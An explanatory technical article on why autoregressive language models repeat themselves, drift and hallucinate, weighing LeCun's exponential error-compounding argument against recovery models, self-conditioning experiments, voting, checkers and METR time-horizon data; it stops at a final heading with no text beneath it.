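# Why autoregressive language models ramble and give plausible wrong answers, and how far their output can be controlled

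## How a language model writes text, and the complaint against it

An autoregressive language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the pieces before it. Most chatbots and writing assistants in use in late 2026 work this way. Critics have long complained that the method itself is defective. They argue that a program that learned to imitate human text and only ever picks the next piece will ramble, repeat itself, state falsehoods confidently and turn abusive, and that its makers have no direct way to fix its output.

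Probably the best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun called autoregressive language models "doomed" and said they "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and "are not controllable". He based this on a short calculation of how errors accumulate over a long answer. He made the case again at New York University in September 2025, as PPC Land reported in *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

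The complaint conflates the order in which the model writes, the goal of its training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the rule for picking each piece of text. Any of these could cause a given fault.

### From text to probabilities

The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take several. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of about 100,000 tokens and a training text of 1 to 20 trillion tokens.

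A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of tokens. For a sequence x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, it does so with the chain rule of probability:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of Australia is", and then a full stop a probability of 0.8, the ending "Canberra." has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The chain rule holds for every probability distribution over sequences, so writing p(x) in this form assumes nothing about language. The approximation comes from using a neural network to estimate the factors. The network has a limited number of parameters, is trained on a limited amount of text, and can use only the tokens in its context window, which can now hold about a million.

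At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has some probability, even one that makes no sense in context.

In the first and largest stage of training, pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters until real text becomes as probable as they can make it. The quantity they minimize is the cross-entropy loss:

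L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token in the training text. With natural logarithms, a token given probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest penalties come from tokens given very low probability. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the probability of the whole training text, which is why the method is called likelihood training. The "right" token is whichever one the text contains. If a web page in the training data wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, raising the probability of "Sydney" there lowers the loss.

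During this training, every prediction starts from the true text. Suppose the training sentence is "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city." After "The capital of Australia is", a model may put most of its probability on "Sydney" and be penalized, but its next prediction still starts from "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) traces it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. It is still the default for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One attraction is speed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that the network can make its predictions for all positions in parallel because the whole document is available in advance.

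### From probabilities to text

To generate text, the network reads the prompt and computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop ends when the software picks a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. If the software picks "Sydney", every later prediction is based on a text that contains "Sydney", because the basic loop has no step for deleting tokens. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on prefixes that people wrote and generating from prefixes that the model wrote itself.

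The rule for picking the next token is called the decoding rule. It is separate from the network, and users or developers can change it without retraining. The table uses a toy vocabulary of six tokens and invented probabilities for what follows "The capital of Australia is". It shows each token's chance of selection, in percent, under five decoding rules.

| Next token | Plain sampling (temperature 1) | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
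|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 50 | 100 | 75.3 | 32.6 | 53.8 |
| Sydney | 25 | 0 | 18.8 | 23.0 | 26.9 |
| Melbourne | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| a | 8 | 0 | 1.9 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| located | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 0 |
| banana | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0 |

Plain sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Temperature is the number the software divides every logit by before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so before rescaling "Canberra" has 0.25 and "Sydney" has 0.0625, and Canberra's lead grows from two to one to four to one. At temperature 2, taking square roots brings the probabilities closer together, and "banana" comes up about once in fifteen tries. As the temperature approaches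 zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, is meant to remove the absurd tokens. The software keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold p. Here the running totals are 0.50, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.93, so with p = 0.9 the software keeps four tokens, then divides their probabilities by 0.93 so that they add up to one again. Top-k sampling, a simpler method, keeps a fixed number of tokens whatever their probabilities. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) attributes the need for these cuts to the "unreliable tail", the many unrealistic continuations to which softmax must give some probability and which can make plain samples incoherent.

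Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable text overall. Beam search comes closer by extending several partial texts in parallel and returning the most probable one it finds.

### Post-training and calibration

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as a web page would. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on answers written by experts, then train it further on judgements of its own output, with people rating its answers or a program checking whether its code runs or its proof holds. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) writes that pretraining makes a token more likely because it came next in an existing text, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes a token more likely because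 the model's own attempt containing it earned a high reward. The model still produces one token at a time, but with different probabilities. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, LeCun objects that fine-tuning on expert answers can cover common questions but always leaves a long tail of others, where "you get nonsense".

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of about 70% should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy: a forecaster who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't predict the next toss. Because a language model can give the same answer in different token sequences, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", researchers often add up the probabilities of all phrasings of an answer before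 checking calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested calibration this way on question-answering and found that base models, even small ones, were well calibrated, at least when they answered without writing out their reasoning. It also compared three versions of one model. The version with preference training, which learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version fine-tuned only on example answers were better calibrated.

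### Four faults

Leo Gao's blog post *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models* is an early statement of the case against autoregressive models. It dates from the time of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that revived interest in machine-written text in 2019. GPT-2 was a base model, and the post predates the assistants that most people now use. Gao thought GPT-2 was far better than its predecessors but suspected that larger models alone might not fix some of its flaws, and singled out two.

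One problem was looping, in which a model keeps repeating a phrase or sentence. Researchers had just found, to some surprise, that GPT-2's most probable texts were among its most repetitive. They blamed the decoding rule, because searching for the most probable text seemed wrong. Gao disagreed, arguing that people hardly ever write endless repetition, so a perfect model of English would already give it a very low probability, and the fault must therefore lie with the training objective. Gao had also written a beam search program for GPT-2 that penalized repeated phrases, and reported results that looked acceptable at first glance, though with "little theoretical justification". A related problem is running on, where the text continues after the answer is complete. A model stops only when it produces the end-of-text token, which competes with every other token at each step.

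Gao attributes the other flaw, drift, to exposure bias. A small oddity in the model's own output becomes part of the context for the next token, which makes the context a little less like the training data and the next prediction worse. Gao quotes the blogger nostalgebraist, who had watched GPT-2's text "fall off a quality cliff after a certain point", but concedes that the evidence was anecdotal. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which every token after an error depends on a corrupted prefix. Drift can make a story's plot wander, or carry one wrong sum in a calculation into the lines below it.

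Gao suggested reinforcement learning as a way forward, though it was impractical at the time for models of GPT-2's size. Gao proposed tuning a pretrained model with reinforcement learning as an intermediate step, which is roughly what developers now do in post-training.

LeCun's 2024 list includes falsehood and toxicity, which do not appear in Gao's post. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model generates in confident wording. In the toy example, plain sampling produces "The capital of Australia is Sydney" one time in four, and the sentence is as fluent as the true one, with nothing in it to show that "Sydney" had a probability of 25%. Drift and hallucination can overlap, but they are separate faults, because "Sydney" may be the first token of an answer, with no error before it. Toxicity includes insults, slurs and threats. LeCun attributes bad behaviour to imitation, saying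 that the models "mimic behaviors from the training set".

### What "control" can mean

People who ask for deterministic control over a model's output may want any of three things, and a system can provide one without the others.

Repeatability means getting identical output from the same input every time. Greedy decoding does not guarantee this, even though it involves no chance. Anthropic warns developers, in the *Method* entry for temperature in its code reference, that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Developers can instead keep the randomness but fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Cohere's developer guide *Predictable Outputs* promises the same tokens for the same seed, though it warns that updates to the model may invalidate this.

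Guaranteed form means that an output is certain to obey a formal rule. The usual example is output in JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data, that must match a schema listing the required fields and the type of value each may hold. The standard technique is constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the rule. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guarantees that a response matches the developer's schema, unless the model refuses for safety reasons or the text reaches the length limit before it is complete.

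Guaranteed content means certainty that what an output says is true, harmless or otherwise as required. OpenAI's promise about structured outputs does not cover this. The company tells developers that these outputs "can still contain mistakes" and that a model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. If a program requests the capital of Australia a thousand times and receives {"capital": "Sydney"} each time, the output is repeatable and correctly formatted but wrong. A model could also answer correctly every time but with different wording. Requirements about content are also harder to write down. Software can check a bracket from the text alone, but whether a sentence is true depends on facts outside the text, and whether it is harmful often depends on who is reading.

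LeCun uses "not controllable" alongside "factual" and "non-toxic", so he is mainly objecting to the content of what the models write. He proposes instead a system that searches for an output satisfying fixed safety objectives each time it acts, so that control comes "by design, not by fine-tuning".

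## Do errors compound as an answer gets longer?

LeCun's claim that autoregressive models are "doomed" rests on a calculation that fits on one slide. LeCun pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each token the model produces has a probability e of taking the answer outside the correct tree. If the answer never gets back in, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

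P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This falls exponentially as n grows, and LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". On Lex Fridman's podcast, he used the same argument to explain hallucination but conceded that treating the errors as independent is "a very strong assumption" (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*).

### Half-lives and assumptions

The formula has a half-life, the length at which the chance of a correct answer drops to 50%. It equals ln 2 / −ln(1 − e), or roughly 0.69/e when e is small.

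| Error rate per token | Half-life in tokens | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A thousand tokens is about 750 English words, so a model with a 1% error rate per token would almost never write a correct page and a half. The blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that halving the error rate would be a great feat but would only double the length of a coherent text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps but can complete tasks ten times as long.

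The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the dispute is over three assumptions: e stays constant throughout the answer, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

A constant e is easy to doubt. After "The capital of Australia", the token "is" carries hardly any risk, while the one after it decides whether the sentence is true. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a large remainder that grammar and context almost dictate. If k of the n tokens are key, with error rate a, and the others have a much lower error rate b, then

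P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. That alone would only slow the decay. If 9% of tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are never wrong, the half-life rises from 69 tokens to about 770, but the decay is still exponential. It stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, so that a long answer contains proportionally fewer risky decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They describe their formula as a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured k, a and b together on one benchmark.

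Independence matters less than LeCun's concession suggests. By the chain rule, the probability of an error-free answer is the product of the probabilities that each token is right given that all the earlier ones were right. If each of these probabilities is at most 1 − e, the answer is error-free with probability at most (1 − e)ⁿ, whether or not the errors are independent. Dependence can, however, make the average error rate misleading. If one token in a hundred is wrong but errors come in runs of ten, a new run starts only about once in a thousand tokens. An answer of 100 tokens then has about a 90% chance of containing no error, compared with 37% if the errors were independent.

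### Adding recovery

That leaves the assumption that a model never recovers. Miranda suggests replacing it with a chain of two states, "on track" and "off track". At each token, a model that is on track goes off it with probability e, and one that is off track gets back with probability r. If pₙ is the probability of being on track after n tokens, then

pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e) · pₙ + r · (1 − pₙ)

For a model that starts on track, the solution is

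pₙ = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r = 0, this reduces to LeCun's formula. When r is above zero, the last term fades as the answer grows, and pₙ settles at r/(e + r). If e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the model stays on track for 100 tokens on average, then off track for five, so it is on track about 95% of the time (100/105), however long the answer is.

| Tokens | Never erred (e = 0.01) | On track now (e = 0.01, r = 0.2) | On track now (e = 0.01, r = 0.01) |
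|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 95.2% | 56.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95.2% | 50.0% |

These values of r are invented for illustration. Miranda proposes fitting both models to data on success at different lengths, but reports no measurements. Recovery also can't help much if errors become more frequent as the text grows. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) caps the chance of recovery from an incorrect state at a constant, but lets the error rate change from step to step as context accumulates. If e rose to 0.5 in the chain above while r stayed at 0.2, the model would be on track only 29% of the time.

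The table also shows that being on track now is very different from never having erred. At 1,000 tokens, the model with r = 0.2 is on track 95% of the time, although it has almost certainly made a mistake somewhere. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction when it notes that one of its bounds covers the chance of a fault-free history, "not terminal correctness".

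Which standard applies depends on the task. Someone who asks for the answer to a maths problem usually cares about the last line, so a wrong step does no harm if the model then corrects it. Likewise, an agent fixing a bug can write a bad patch, see a test fail and write another. Every line of a machine-checked proof must be valid, but the model can discard any number of failed drafts before the final one. Most prose falls in between, since a reader will forgive a clumsy phrase but not a false date, even if the essay gets back to its subject afterwards.

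In other tasks, mistakes can't be repaired within the answer. An agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account can't undo it by noticing the mistake in the next sentence. In exact copying, acknowledging a mistake adds text that isn't in the original, which is another error. Current models still show the decline LeCun's formula predicts in copying tasks. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports other researchers' finding that the share of error-free copies falls as a string gets longer, even when the string is far shorter than the context window. It also cites a test on contracts in which the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reproduced passages exactly in only 56% of cases. Repeated phrases within a string also made copying harder, so length wasn't the only cause.

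### How earlier mistakes affect later ones

During training, a language model predicts the next word of text written by people, but when it answers, it continues from its own text. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is a reason to expect the error rate to rise during an answer. Arbuzov and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues recount that Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy the same year, because it trains a model on its own output and can reward it for correcting mistakes instead of adding to them. Researchers later disagreed about how much exposure bias mattered in practice and whether models could recover from a bad prefix without such training.

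*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger one. A student trained on a fixed set of texts never sees its own mistakes during training. Developers can train it on its own output instead, which reduces the mismatch between training and use but makes training less efficient.

A model can also build on a mistake it has just made. If it starts its answer to "Is 91 prime?" with "Yes", its next sentence may be consistent with that answer and say that 91 has no divisors except one and itself, although 91 is 7 × 13. Researchers call this snowballing, and Zhang and colleagues described it in language models in 2023. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the same pattern whenever a key token is wrong. The tokens after it tend to be consistent with the error, so the text is fluent and its errors are clustered.

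Sinha and colleagues tested how much a model's past errors matter. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and five of the seven models tested made almost no mistakes on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, fewer than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

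The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total, so the drop didn't come from counting the same mistake repeatedly. The error rate therefore rose during a run, and LeCun's assumption that it stays constant was too optimistic.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing how many were wrong. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to produce likely continuations will continue a pattern of errors,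 just as it continues a pattern of examples in a prompt.

Larger models stayed accurate for longer. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they were still vulnerable to self-conditioning, so size alone does not remove it.

The Qwen3 "thinking" models, trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer, did not have this problem. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the problem, and telling them to check their answers did not fully solve it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue whatever is in its context. They also noticed that the thinking models' reasoning never referred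 back to earlier answers, which could also explain the result. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too, which supports this second explanation. But ignoring earlier answers may not work for many real tasks, because they require a model to use what it wrote earlier.

The running sum is an artificial task, although Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including an online shopping test. The effect of a long run on accuracy depends on what each step involves. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a simple counter that went up by one each time stayed accurate where the running sum had failed. The paper attributes this to difficulty, since the running sum required a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn. It also cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, which found that models that go wrong in a conversation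 don't recover.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tried to separate the effect of earlier errors from that of length in ordinary long answers. It scored each answer claim by claim and varied whether the preceding text was correct. It found that earlier correctness largely determined later correctness, while length added a smaller, bounded decline. This contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, because errors led to more errors. It also contradicts the idea that every extra token adds the same risk of error, since an answer that has gone well so far is likely to keep going well.

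### A theorem that rules out recovery

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, from July 2026, proves a more general version of LeCun's formula. The theorem measures the distance between the output and a reference answer, and counts the output as acceptable if that distance stays within a tolerance. It supposes that at every step, even after a perfect prefix, there is a probability of at least ε that the next token breaks the tolerance on its own. The chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is then at most

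γ(L) · exp(−εL)

For small ε, exp(−εL) nearly equals (1 − ε)ᴸ. The factor γ(L) is at most one and shrinks as earlier errors use up the tolerance, so the theorem amounts to LeCun's formula multiplied by a penalty for drift.

The theorem's conclusion depends on the assumption that adding tokens never brings the output closer to the reference. A later token therefore can't undo an earlier error, which is the same as setting r to zero in the two-state chain. Consider the output "7 × 8 = 54. No, it's 56." A teacher would probably accept it, but under this assumption it can't return to the correct answer after "54". The theorem shows what follows if models can't recover, but gives no evidence about whether they can. It fits exact copying well, but it fits much worse for a reasoning model that discards its working and returns a final line.

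The bound also assumes that every step carries a risk of at least ε, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem. If most tokens carry almost no risk, as Arbuzov and colleagues argue, then ε is close to zero and the bound is very loose, even when a few key tokens are risky.

The paper uses the theorem to argue that code is more robust than poetry. Each token in code depends mainly on its neighbours, so an error stays local, while one bad line can spoil a whole poem. This is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't establish it. The paper proves that γ(L) is at least exp(−c₁L) for code-like tasks and at most 2·exp(−c₂L) for poem-like tasks, but it gives no values for c₁ and c₂. By the paper's definition, γ(L) is at least exp(−L/2) for every task, so the bound for code is informative only if c₁ is well below one half.

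The author also shows that a perfect checker would slow the decline if it inspected the text at intervals and replaced any faulty prefix with a correct one. The checker would make the corrections that, under the theorem, the model cannot make itself.

### Checking and voting

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* attributes compounding errors to the training data rather than to the autoregressive method. It argues that a model would need a huge collection of its own mistakes with human corrections to learn to recover, and that such a collection will probably never exist. Reinforcement learning has since provided a substitute. It rewards the model's own attempts when they end well, even if they contain mistakes, so no human has to write the corrections.

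Developers can also correct errors while the model is working. The simplest way is to have the model attempt each step several times and take the majority answer. Suppose a model gets a step wrong 1% of the time and its attempts are independent. At least two of three attempts will be wrong only 0.03% of the time, so voting raises the half-life from 69 steps to about 2,300. Five attempts raise it to about 70,000.

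*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this much further. Its system, MAKER, solved a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves. It used a separate language model call to propose each move and repeated the call until one candidate won the vote. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, which meets the "never erred" standard. Under LeCun's formula, a system that made only one attempt at each step would need an error rate below one in a million to succeed even half the time. Most of the model calls came in the first three rounds of voting, after which the number of undecided steps fell exponentially.

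Such a puzzle is ideal for voting because each move is small and has one right answer. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting over whole answers to their running-sum task lengthened the runs only slightly. Voting also fails when the attempts share the same mistake. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital may give that answer every time.

When a checker replaces the vote, LeCun's formula comes back in another form. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that checks each step and retries if the check fails, up to a maximum of R attempts. Let ρ be the highest chance that the checker rejects an attempt, and α the highest chance that a step it accepts is wrong. The probability of completing N steps with no wrong step accepted is at least

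[(1 − ρᴿ) · (1 − α)]ᴺ

More retries shrink ρᴿ but don't change α. Errors the checker catches only add time, but those it misses still compound. In an example from the paper, a task has 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02% of accepted steps are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1% of accepted steps were wrong, the guarantee would drop below 37%. The bound is exact when errors are irreversible, but a system that can repair an accepted mistake later may do better. The paper's experiments, on mathematics and arithmetic, don't test the guarantee directly.

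### How long a task models can complete

Sinha and colleagues measured how long a running sum a model could complete. They gave it many words at once and looked for the largest number of words it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If LeCun's formula applied here, GPT-5's error rate would be about one in 10,000 steps. This task is easy to split into independent parts, so the results may not carry over to tasks where each step depends on the last.

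The best-known measure for realistic work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the number of hours a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and the model can run code and see what fails. Only the final result counts, so a model can make mistakes along the way and still succeed if it corrects them.

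By this measure, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 figure was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. METR published a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

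The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

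Agents' success on long tasks is hard to reconcile with a fixed and substantial error rate per token. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, e is about seven in a million by LeCun's formula. Agents probably make many more mistakes than that and fix most of them. In METR's data, length also poorly predicts whether an agent will fail a particular task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from a small constant risk at every token, tasks of similar length should have had similar success rates.

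Written reasoning fits the formula even less well, because it makes the output longer and more often correct. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning, and put the 50% horizon of models like GPT-5.5 at about three minutes. That is far shorter than the hours METR measured, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ.

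Progress is slower on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. This may be partly because agents find it harder to recover from mistakes on such tasks. An agent can see that a test has failed, but it has no comparable signal that a research idea is dull.

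Performance still falls with length on some tasks with checkable results. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each event must physically cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. When the same model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents, its score fell less than that of any other system tested, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

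Even if every step is equally likely to succeed, the chance that all of them succeed falls as steps are added, so a decline like this does not by itself show that mistakes make later mistakes more likely. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's success on each stage separately, using those results to predict its success on the whole task, and comparing the prediction with the actual result. If the predicted success rate is 72% and the actual rate is 30%, the 42-point gap needs another explanation, such as self-conditioning. An agent that does better than predicted has probably corrected some of its own errors. No theory yet predicts which of these will happen. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that there is no predictive account of the decline.

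## Is the left-to-right order to blame, or the likelihood objective?

LeCun's complaint about autoregressive models conflates their left-to-right order with their likelihood training. Researchers can change either one and keep the other. Some have trained left-to-right models on a different objective, and others have built models that fill in text in any order.

### What the chain rule allows

The chain rule holds for every distribution over texts, so for each one there is a next-token predictor that matches it exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, consider this the most tempting defence of the autoregressive method. Take a novelist who plans every detective story in full before writing a word. A perfect next-token predictor for these stories would give each possible next token the probability that the novelist would write it, given the text so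 far. Sampling from it one token at a time would produce the same plots, clues and endings as often as the novelist does. The chain rule works equally well from right to left, so the order by itself does not exclude any distribution.

This defence assumes that the network can compute the probabilities. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* points out that the computation a standard model does for each token grows only polynomially with the length of the text, so the model can't represent distributions in which the next token is too hard to work out. Suppose every text consists of a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. To predict the first digit of a factor, the model would have to factor the number, which is extremely slow by any published method for ordinary computers. If the factors came first, the model would only have to multiply them. In such cases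 the order matters a great deal, and more data or training would not help.

The paper names two alternatives. Energy-based models score whole texts but are hard to sample from. Autoregressive models with latent variables produce hidden intermediate text before the visible text, which makes the visible text's probability hard to compute. Reasoning models resemble the second kind, because they write their working before they answer and many workings can lead to the same answer.

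### Likelihood training when no model fits

Likelihood training works well if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues showing that, in this case, a model trained on enough texts comes close to the true distribution. For a fixed set of candidate models, the guarantee is no weaker for long texts than for short ones.

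A finite network probably can't reproduce the distribution of all human writing, a problem researchers call misspecification. The best achievable model is then the one closest to that distribution, but likelihood training may produce a much worse one.

To compare models, both Rohatgi and colleagues and a November 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution p and the model's distribution q:

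h² = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

The sum runs over all possible texts x. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no texts in common. A kind of text that makes up a fraction ρ of the total can add at most 2ρ to the sum. The log loss has no such limit. If the model predicts every token of a rare text badly, the loss grows with the number of tokens, so a long rare text can add more to the loss than many common ones.

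Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, show the effect with a very small model. Each text is a context followed by H tokens, and each token is 0 or 1. A rare context, with probability 1/H, always leads to a run of ones. After the common context, the tokens are fair coin flips. The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 and gives the token "1" these probabilities:

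- after the rare context, σ(θ)
- after the common context, σ(θ/√H)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is 50% at t = 0 and about 73% at t = 1. Setting θ to 0 makes the model exactly right in the common context but gives 50% in the rare one, where the correct probability is 100%. Setting θ to 1 raises that 50% only to 73% and slightly biases the coin flips in the common context. By Hellinger distance, the best θ is at or very near 0, which leaves the probability in the rare context near 50%.

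Likelihood training sets θ = 1. The rare context appears in only one text in H, but all H tokens of that text count, so it contributes as much to the average loss as a single token that appears in every text. Raising θ from 0 to 1 reduces that contribution by 0.38, from 0.69 to 0.31. In the common context, the bias adds a loss of only about 1/(8H) per token, or about 0.125 for the whole text. The total loss therefore falls, even though the model is now wrong about almost every text it will write.

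| Tokens per text (H) | Error at θ = 0 | Error at θ = 1, which likelihood training chooses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.063 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.00020 | 0.062 | 309 |

When texts are 10,000 tokens long, the model gives "1" a probability of 50.25% after the common context, instead of the true 50%. No reader could notice this from one token, but a typical text has 5,025 ones instead of 5,000, a shift of half a standard deviation.

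Exposure bias plays no part in this example. The tokens are independent once the context is known, so a mistake in one token can't affect the next. For the same reason, a model that wrote the tokens from right to left would fail in the same way. More data wouldn't help either, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

### How much of the error is avoidable

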